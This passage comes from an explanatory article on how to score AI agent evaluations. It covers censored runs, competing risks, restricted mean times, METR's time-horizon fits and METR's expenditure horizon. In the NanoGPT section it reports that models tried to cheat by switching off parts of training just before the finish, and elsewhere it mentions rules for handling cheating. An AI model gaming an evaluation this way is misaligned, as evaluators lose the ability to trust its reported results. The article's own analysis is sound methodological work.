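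Timeouts are also more common on hard tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 6.4% of runs on the hardest of three tiers reached the time limit, compared with about 3% on the other two. This doesn't bias the curve if all tasks have the same limit, because all unfinished runs stop at the same time and the curve ends there. But if a suite stopped its hardest tasks after two hours and the others after five, only easier tasks would remain after hour two, and the pooled curve would be too optimistic. The scorer should then estimate a separate curve for each group of tasks and average the curves only up to the shortest limit.

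Many evaluators discard interrupted runs. In their breakdown of how Terminal-Bench runs ended, Buchanan and colleagues kept passes, wrong answers and timeouts but filtered out equipment failures, which made up roughly 27% of all trials. Discarding a run loses no information if the login failed or the container never started, because a run that ends at minute zero doesn't affect a Kaplan-Meier curve anyway. But if the provider interrupted a run after three hours, discarding it loses the evidence that the agent hadn't solved the task by then.

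The other option is to rerun failed runs. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), which has agents build virtual models of living tissue, reran those that ended through infrastructure failures, starting from scratch with the full four-hour budget, and counted timeouts as results. Counting timeouts this way was enough because only 4 of 225 runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and none of 375 by GPT-6 Luna reached the limit. The median run took 70 minutes for Sol and 44 for Luna. Censored times are more useful when runs last 20 hours, because repeating them is expensive and reruns can favour short successes over long failures (see the section on limits).

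### Why a wrong submission is not a censored time

With more time, A might have solved some of the tasks it timed out on. C's three wrong submissions would still have been wrong, because C had declared the work finished at minute 15.

Recording those three runs as censored treats them as if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the seven runs that continued past minute 15. All seven succeeded at minute 20, so the estimate is that C solves 100% of its tasks by then, when the true figure is 70%. This mistake would move C from second place to first, ahead of B's 80%.

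Statisticians call an ending that rules out the event of interest a *competing risk*. The right quantity to estimate is the *cumulative incidence*, which *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) defines for each kind of ending as the probability that the run has ended in that way by time t. For correct solutions, the calculation adds up one term for each success time:

F(t) = U₁ × d₁/n₁ + U₂ × d₂/n₂ + …

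Here d and n are as before, and U is the estimated share of runs that had not ended, correctly or wrongly, just before that success. At minute 15, three of C's ten runs end with wrong submissions, which leaves U = 0.7. At minute 20, all seven remaining runs succeed, so F = 0.7 × 7/7 = 70%. The same calculation gives 30% for wrong submissions. At any minute, the shares of correct, wrong and unfinished runs add up to 100%.

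*Competing Risks* (2025), a paper on risk estimation and algorithmic fairness, shows that the error from treating competing endings as censored grows with the probability of such an ending. Treating wrong answers as censored therefore inflates results most for the agents that submit the most of them.

A common shortcut is to give each wrong submission an infinite solving time, so it always stays in the count. This gives C its correct 70%, but it is exact only if nothing interrupts a run before the common limit. Suppose two of ten runs end with wrong submissions at minute 15, outages end four at minute 20, and the last four succeed at minute 30. Cumulative incidence gives 80%, but the shortcut gives 67% because the two failed runs stay in the count while the outages remove runs that might have succeeded.

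#### Right, wrong and unfinished maths answers

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply competing-risks analysis to language models, measuring time in output tokens. They collected ten answers per problem from each of ten models on 2,787 competition maths problems, and cut off any answer that reached 4,096 tokens. When asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third attempt, it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit.

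Their counts for the 1,387 problems they kept for evaluation show how much the treatment of unfinished answers matters. These are the five models with the most correct answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 98.2% |
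| Qwen3.5 35B | 91.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |

Gemma4 31B leads by 2.5 percentage points when every answer counts. When only finished answers count, it drops to fifth and Qwen3.5 35B rises from fourth to first.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated each model's *hazard*, the rate at which answers still in progress finish at a given token count. For all ten models, the hazard of a correct finish rose early and then fell. For some, including Gemma4 31B, the hazard of a wrong finish eventually exceeded that of a correct one, so a late answer was more likely to be wrong than right. The models gave short answers without tools, and long agent runs may behave differently.

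### A mean that stops at the limit

The *restricted mean time* averages each run's solving time or a chosen limit τ, whichever is smaller, so it avoids guessing how long stopped runs would have taken. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) defines it equivalently as the area, up to τ, under the curve of the fraction of tasks still unsolved.

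For A, all tasks are unsolved for the first 10 minutes and 40% are unsolved for the next 50, so the restricted mean up to minute 60 is 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30 minutes. For B it is 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 48 minutes. These restricted means equal the agents' PAR-1 scores, as they always do when all runs share one limit and nothing else interrupts them. C's restricted mean also equals its PAR-1 score, 32, if its wrong submissions count as never solved. The PAR-1 scores that Chen and colleagues report for their three programs are likewise restricted means up to 300 seconds.

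The two measures differ when runs stop at different times. In the five-run example, the restricted mean up to minute 40 is 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.533 × 20 = 28.7 minutes. Averaging the five recorded times gives 23 minutes because it treats the two runs interrupted by outages as solved. Counting those two runs as 40 minutes each gives an average of 30 minutes.

Average running time differs from a restricted mean because agents can lower it by stopping early without a solution. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real machine-learning research repositories with a 12-hour limit. Claude, in a harness called ARG, stopped after 0.8 hours on average and succeeded in 19.8% of runs. GPT-5 in the same harness worked for 3.4 hours on average and succeeded in 49.0%. Much of the difference in running time came from Claude stopping early without a solution. If each failure counts as 12 hours, Claude's restricted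 mean is at least 9.6 hours and GPT-5's is at most 9.5, so GPT-5 is faster by this measure. *DeltaML-Bench* concludes that average runtimes cannot distinguish fast solving from early stopping, and that doing so requires solving times for individual runs.

*DecompGym* (2026), in which agents design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, reports the mean time until an agent succeeds or uses up ten attempts. Letting Claude Sonnet 5 reflect on its failed attempts cut this time from 121.4 to 107.9 seconds. But an agent that rushed through ten bad attempts would also get a short time. The paper also plots how many problems each agent had solved within each time budget, and failing quickly doesn't raise that number.

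### When two curves cross

If one agent has solved at least as many tasks as another at every minute up to the limit, it can't rank lower under any shorter limit, PAR-k with k of 1 or more, or any utility function that never rises with time. The scorer therefore doesn't need to worry about which of these measures to use.

The choice matters if the curves cross. C's curve passes A's at minute 20, and B's passes both at minute 45. These crossings are why A leads on restricted mean time while B leads on success rate, and why the order of the three agents changed with the limit and the penalty.

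*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compares models that control a robot arm as it moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. It plots a Kaplan-Meier curve of the time each model needed per item, and some of the curves cross. Timeouts count as censored times, while lost items and safety stops count as infinite times. A person controlling the same arm by hand provided a reference. Arkhangelskiy works for the robotics company Positronic Robotics.

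| Model | Items placed within 30 seconds | Restricted mean up to 240 seconds | Chance of beating the human's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 seconds | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 seconds | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 seconds | 13.4% |

ACT places more items very quickly but takes longer on the rest, so it ranks last of these three on the restricted mean but first on the chance of beating the human. The human's restricted mean was only 10.5 seconds, so the last column depends almost entirely on the first few seconds of each attempt. The gap between GR00T and OpenPI is too small to be meaningful, and their order reverses when Arkhangelskiy compares each model with the human object by object and averages the ratios.

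Runs in *PhAIL* are censored at different times, so entering failures as infinite times should make the curves somewhat too low, especially for models with many hard failures. Even so, a leaderboard with only one of the three columns would have hidden the crossing. When curves cross, the scorer should publish them, say where they cross, and choose the headline measure based on the users' deadline, preferably before seeing the results.

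### Four treatments of stopped runs compared

In *Run2Survive*, Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020) tested whether how stopped runs are treated matters when choosing a solver for each new problem. They used 26 collections of past solver runs, each with 2 to 31 solvers. The share of runs that had hit the time limit ranged from 7% to 73.5% across the collections. In each collection, they trained a selection method on nine-tenths of the problems and tested it on the rest, ten times over. They scored the choices with PAR-10, on the scale from the previous section that compares a method with the best single solver.

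They first gave existing selection methods the same data in three forms, with the stopped runs left out, entered at the limit, or entered at ten times the limit. Leaving them out worked worst. Entering the limit worked best for three of the four methods tested and the tenfold penalty for the other, though the two gave similar results. A more elaborate technique, which repeatedly estimates how long each stopped run would have taken, did not improve the median score of the method they tried it on.

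They then modelled the censored times directly. For each solver, they trained many decision trees to group similar past problems, estimated the chance within each group that the solver would still be running after a given time, and averaged over the trees. One version chose the solver with the lowest expected runtime, another the lowest expected PAR-10, and a third used a tuned function that penalises long runtimes more heavily. The three versions beat the best form of every existing method on 8, 13 and 12 of the 26 collections, and all three had better mean and median scores. The tuned version beat the best single solver on all but one collection, and no existing method was as consistent.

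Modelling the stopped runs therefore helped, but on at least half of the collections some older method did as well or better. Recording the time limit as the completion time probably did so well because choosing a solver requires only the right order, and an error that shortens every solver's time by a similar amount doesn't change the order. On a leaderboard that reports how long agents take, the same error would make the published times too short. The study also covers only conventional solvers and has no category for wrong answers.

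Correcting for the error can go wrong too. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* describes a selector that records the time limit as the completion time for each run that times out, then widens its margin of error to compensate. The selector chooses the solver whose completion time could plausibly be shortest, and the margins became so wide that it chose solvers that had timed out over solvers that never had.

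### Timing failures instead of successes

The same tools can show when agents fail. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a small reward, which ended the run, or kept waiting for a larger one. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models and varied the persona the agent had to play, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to use a tool for questioning itself. The event was claiming the small reward, so the runs censored at step 20 were the successful ones.

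Every run had the same 20 steps and only 15 runs were invalid, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is almost exactly the share of agents still waiting at each step. The hazard, which is the risk that an agent still waiting gives in at a given step, is more informative. About 6% of agents gave in at the first step, and the risk was low afterwards. GPT-4o-mini's risk stayed low almost throughout, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose again near the end. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for agents told to play an adult.

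The study reports that 17.6% of agents gave in, but its count of 14,025 is 16.6% of the runs. The higher figure is apparently an average over experimental conditions. The study also reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps and a median of about 17 steps among the agents that gave in. These can't both be right, because if half of those agents had lasted 17 steps, the restricted mean would have been above 17. The median probably includes agents that never gave in.

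Waiting for a reward is far simpler than building software, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks, but the approach would also work for them. A developer could use the hazard to see whether an agent tends to submit wrong work in the first ten minutes or after several hours, because early and late errors may need different fixes.

### What happens after the limit

A's curve ends at minute 60 with 60% solved. Its four stopped runs might all have succeeded a minute later, or never. Up to minute 120, A's restricted mean could be anywhere from 30 to 54 minutes, and B's from 48 to 60. C's is exactly 50 because all its runs had ended. The upper figures are the agents' PAR-2 scores, so using PAR-2 in effect means assuming that a stopped run would not have succeeded in another hour. Without that assumption, either A or B could rank ahead of C or behind it.

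To narrow these ranges, the scorer needs a model of the tail, the part of the curve after the limit, and different models give very different answers. A solved six tasks in 300 minutes of total work. At that constant rate, it would solve 91% of tasks by minute 120. If it can never solve the other four tasks, the figure stays at 60%. The constant rate fits A badly because it predicts only 18% solved by minute 10, when A had already solved all six. But even a model that fitted perfectly up to minute 60 would be untested after that point.

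There is some evidence against constant rates. Jiang and colleagues compared their model with a version in which the hazards did not change with the token count. The constant version's predictions of how often at least one of several answers would be correct were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.9 for the full model. But they make no predictions beyond their 4,096-token cap. For solvers, Tornede and colleagues criticise a common technique that assumes a normal distribution, because a few runs typically take extremely long.

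Longer runs are the only direct evidence of completion times past the limit. The scorer can resume a sample of the stopped runs from their saved states instead of raising the limit for every run. Resuming all four of A's stopped runs for another hour would take at most four hours in total and would show the share A solves by minute 120. If there are too many runs to resume, the scorer should choose the sample at random, because picking those that look closest to success would make the agent seem faster than it is.

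## Time horizons and what failed runs do to them

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long they take the agent, so an unfinished run affects it only through the pass or fail that the evaluator records.

### How METR fits the curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. About four engineers typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each agent then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

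METR fits a curve to each agent's results that gives the chance of success on a task of human length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives a success probability of one half when t = h. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length.

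To read off the 80% horizon, set the formula equal to 0.8. Then (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, which gives:

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

For an agent with h = 120 minutes, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes if b = 1 and 21 minutes if b = 0.8.

Before fitting the curve, METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four. It gets its margins of error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and taking the range of the middle 95% of the results.

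A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

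### Horizons for the three agents

Calculating time horizons for A, B and C requires a human time for each of their ten tasks. Suppose the tasks take a person 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours or four hours, with two tasks at each length. Ten runs are too few to estimate the slope b for each agent, so suppose also that b = 1 for all three. The fitted h is then the value at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number.

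| Agent | Solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 99 minutes | 25 minutes |
| C | 7 | 168 minutes | 42 minutes |
| B | 8 | 315 minutes | 79 minutes |

Ranking the agents by horizon gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, because the horizon depends only on how many runs passed when all agents attempt the same tasks equally often and share one slope. B's 45 minutes per task and C's false claims of success have no effect. The differences between agents are larger in horizon than in success rate. B solved a third more tasks than A, but its horizon is more than three times as long.

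A horizon also needs failures. If the scorer left out A's four timeouts, only successes would remain, and no finite h would fit them.

### What faults and low limits do to the curve

Suppose equipment faults ruin a tenth of an agent's runs at every task length, and the evaluator counts them as failures. The success rate at each length is then 0.9 / (1 + (t/h)^b). With h = 120 and b = 1, this curve crosses 50% at 96 minutes instead of 120, and 80% at 15 minutes instead of 30. The 80% horizon falls by a larger proportion because the agent otherwise rarely fails on short tasks, so faults make up a large share of its failures there. The curve stays below 90% at every task length, so the agent has no 90% horizon.

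Refitting METR's formula to these results would give slightly different figures, because the formula has to approach 100% on very short tasks and the faulty data don't. The table shows the refitted values for a suite with the same number of tasks at each of nine lengths, doubling from 7.5 minutes to 32 hours. In the last two rows, the token or time limit is so low that the harness stops every run on tasks of eight hours or more.

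| What happened to the runs | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| A tenth ruined, read directly from the curve | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A tenth ruined, curve refitted | 84 minutes | 16 minutes |
| All runs on the three longest lengths stopped and counted as failures | 92 minutes | 34 minutes |
| The three longest lengths removed from the suite | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |

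The low limit *raises* the 80% horizon. Because the agent now fails every long task, the fitted curve becomes steeper and also predicts more success on short tasks. In a note on the method's limitations, METR explains that the reverse can happen too, with better results on tasks the agent solves 20% of the time lowering its 80% horizon. An 80% horizon may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the tasks an agent solves 80% of the time.

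Removing the longest tasks would not bias the estimate here, because the remaining tasks still follow the original curve, but it would widen the margin of error. The estimated horizon would rise if only the timed-out runs were removed and any long tasks the agent solved were kept.

METR's restarts and token checks should limit both problems in its figures, but they may affect other evaluators' horizons more. AISI's cyber horizons grew about sevenfold when it raised the token limit, so evaluators should report the limit next to the estimate.

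### When people fail

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. Suppose five engineers attempt a task. Three finish, in 60, 90 and 120 minutes, and two give up after three hours. METR would use the geometric mean of the three successes, 87 minutes. The median of the successes is 90 minutes, but a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which assumes the two failures would have taken longer than three hours, gives a median of 120 minutes.

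METR acknowledges that using survival analysis in this way would increase its task lengths. It left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. That is a good reason not to record them as people who could never do it. But an attempt that ends after three hours because of an unrelated problem is still a censored time, and dropping it makes the task look shorter. (A confident wrong answer after one hour is different, as it was for the agents.)

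Longer human task times raise an agent's horizon, because the agent gets credit for solving longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. Adding the uncertainty in human times widened the margins of error by 14%. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variant, because lengthening every task by a similar factor shifts all the agents' horizons together. A possible bias that remains untested is that if METR assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, which could change the trend.

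Replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary mean would lengthen the average task by about 25%, according to METR. METR's engineers were also new to each task, so a person who already knew the code would probably be faster. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is too small and too biased for the results to mean much. ErnestScribbler's figures support this criticism more for the horizon of any one model than for the trend. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

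*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failed human attempts differently, fitting a success curve to people as well as to the agent. It defines the horizon as the task length up to which the agent is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But if people often failed for irrelevant reasons, their curve is too low, which makes the agent's horizon too long.

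### Too few long tasks

The fit needs some tasks that an agent usually fails, and the best agents are running out of them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of 2025's leading models. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

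METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and increases the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its runs to AISI's Inspect software and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

Models soon reached the limits of what the larger suite could measure. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

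For example, agent B's horizon of 315 minutes (5.25 hours) is longer than its longest task, which takes a person four hours. If B had solved seven tasks instead of eight, its horizon would have been 2.8 hours. With nine, it would have been 12.9 hours, so one run on one of the longest tasks can more than double the estimate.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates. METR explains that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative sample of tasks affects them all similarly. Even so, it advises against caring whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the last one's.

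#### A mistake in the fit

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from reaching extreme values. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Such a penalty usually pulls the slope towards zero, making the curve too flat. For a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which would explain why the recent models' horizons were inflated most.

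Comparisons between horizons published before and after that date should use METR's corrected values for both. A 20% correction can reverse the order of two models with similar horizons, even though it is small next to an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 models and METR's 228 tasks by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could only stay level or rise.

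Their curve is close to straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

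The two proposed statistical models were fitted to some task families and used to predict success on the others. Both had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. In its March note, METR had called it relatively unlikely that letting difficulty differ from human time would have such a large effect.

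The correction changes how to interpret the trend more than its shape. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

The relationship between human time and agents' success may not stay linear beyond the longest tasks tested so far, and in some kinds of work it hardly exists. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR follow-up that found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks. METR mentions that in OpenAI's suite of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model succeeded. An evaluator starting a suite in a new field should therefore plot success against human time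 before reporting a time horizon.

### Agreement between repeated runs

If all runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, the runs would all pass or all fail for about 60% of agent-task pairs. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. Task length therefore leaves out much of what decides whether an agent can do a task, and extra runs of the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

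This agreement also limits how much the time horizon shrinks when an agent must succeed consistently. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing all four attempts at a task (pass^4). On average, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in METR's original data and 2.39 times shorter in Time Horizon 1.1.

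For an agent with a 120-minute horizon, the horizon for four successes is about 50 minutes. It would have been only 23 minutes if all tasks of the same length had been equally hard for the agent, with b = 1. If the agent had always solved or always failed each task, the horizon would have stayed at 120 minutes.

### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

If task length is measured by how long a human takes, a curve of success against task length looks like a survival curve with failure as the event. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human time. An agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour ones.

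Later fits used a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 when the risk of failure is constant and below 1 when the risk falls over time. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton estimated in a 2026 analysis that the parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that the risk systematically declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second.

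#### The case against a falling risk

Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks and never follows one task from start to finish. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Suppose also that its risk of failure is constant within each group, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent loss in the last hour |
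|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |

The apparent hourly risk falls from 42% to 13% because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy group, although no task becomes safer as it goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao proves that the problem is general. Any curve of METR's form with b of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk or from tasks whose risk rises. When b is above 1, only a rising risk fits within Zhao's model. Readers can check which case applies from published figures, since b is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the estimates of b were 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5.

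#### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can distinguish between the explanations. In the table, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.92² and 0.25², or 45%. One run of a two-hour task has the same chance of succeeding, because when the risk per hour is constant, the total risk over two hours is the same in one run or two.

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, a failure is more likely in two one-hour runs than in one two-hour run, so a single task with the same chance of failure as the two short runs is longer than two hours. If the risk rises, that task is shorter than two hours. In general, its length is 2^(1/k) times the length of one short run, where k is above 1 for a rising risk and below 1 for a falling one.

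Zhao applied this test to METR's public run data. No model's 95% interval was entirely in the range for falling risk in any of the main analyses. The table shows how many intervals were entirely in the range for rising risk, among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes.

| Runs compared | Original data | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
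| All pairs, only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row controls for shared faults. If METR launches several runs of a task together and an outage ruins them, those runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and their agreement looks like evidence of a rising risk. Zhao therefore compared runs from batches that started at least an hour apart. The main analyses also exclude runs that ended in fatal errors, though including them changed the count for only one model.

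The last row shows a serious weakness. The result for Time Horizon 1.1 disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times, so it may partly depend on how experts estimated times for the other tasks.

The test also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task, just longer. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the same pattern would appear without any change in risk during a run. Settling this would require stopping the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length. Until then, Zhao's objection to the claim that risk falls is stronger than the evidence that it rises.

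Whether to split up a long job depends partly on how the risk of failure changes as the agent works. If the risk is constant, splitting a four-hour job into two independent two-hour jobs doesn't change the chance of finishing all the work. Splitting helps if the risk rises over time but hurts if it falls, because the agent has to go through the risky early stage twice.

### Horizons at 99%

Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the horizon at a success rate of 99% or more, which depends largely on the shape of the curve. All four curves below have a 50% horizon of two hours.

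| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 24 minutes | 17 seconds | 16% |
| METR's formula, b = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |
| METR's formula, b = 0.8 | 21 minutes | 23 seconds | 25% |

The 80% horizons differ by less than a factor of two, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of six. The constant-risk curve has the longest horizons at high reliability but gives the lowest success rate on eight-hour tasks.

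These figures describe average success over tasks of a given length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates that average from success on a task of typical difficulty for its length. Zhao reports that choosing one measure over the other changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A buyer who gives an agent varied work needs the average, because some of the tasks will be unusually hard. Moss also fitted four models of how horizons grow over time, which matched METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

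METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could pass more than 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. The same would happen if 2% of runs hit equipment faults that were counted as failures. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, but their length can't be calculated from the growth rate alone. A published 99% horizon that comes from extending the fitted curve depends mostly on the formula used for the curve.

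### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended work to the suite, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

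Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When the models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks addresses the suite's shortage of them, but it brings back the problem of determining how long tasks take people. An estimate is weaker evidence than a timed attempt, and Zhao's result for Time Horizon 1.1 shows that a conclusion can depend on which of the two METR used. Nguyen and Fithian's warning also applies, because difficulty for agents may rise with human time at a different rate among very long tasks than among the old ones.

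Failed runs are harder to interpret when the task is open-ended. If a program fails its tests, evaluators can still use it to see how much of the work the agent completed. But if METR's staff judge a finished evaluation design useless, a pass-or-fail score gives it the same zero as a run that never produced a design. For such tasks, evaluators can only distinguish an agent with poor judgement from one that ran out of time by checking the record of how each run ended.

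A horizon from the new suite also shouldn't simply extend a trend line fitted to horizons from the old one. The safest comparison uses models measured on both suites, with the same token limits and rule for handling cheating. That rule alone can greatly change the estimated horizon, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### Improvement per dollar

METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't require runs to be scored as pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The costs include human labour, running the agent and computing for experiments.

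Suppose people must spend $2,500 for each 1% speedup of a program. An agent achieves a 1% speedup for $1,000 but reaches 1.2% only after spending $3,000 in total. People would also get 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates both suggested about 16 hours of human work per 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs roughly $2,500.

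Six AI models then worked alone from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found that they were noise.

This measure handles failed work more evenly than the time horizon does. Money an agent spends without result still counts as a cost, whether the run timed out, crashed or followed a bad idea. Failed human work counts too, and the contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the time horizon.

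The expenditure horizon still depends on an uncertain estimate of what people pay for each 1% gain. If they pay $2,500, an agent whose total gain is 1.5% can't have a horizon above $3,750, and if they pay half as much, the ceiling is $1,875. The evidence also comes from a single contest in which most of the easy improvements had already been made, and the agents worked without human help. The models also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so someone has to check every gain.

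The expenditure horizon suits work that can always be improved a little, such as making a program faster or a forecast more accurate. A language server that has to match every response, or an audit that has to be correct, has no comparable scale of improvement to weigh against the money spent, so the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a failure on those tasks.

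## Scoring wrong answers, cheating and risky actions

A pass-or-fail score gives a wrong submission the same zero as no submission. An agent that is stuck near the limit should therefore submit whatever it has, because the work might pass.

### When a submission is worth the risk

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong submissions. Suppose a correct submission earns 1 point, no submission earns 0, and a wrong one costs c points. An agent with a chance p of being right can expect this many points from submitting:

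p − c × (1 − p)

The result is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Charge for a wrong submission (c) | Submitting pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

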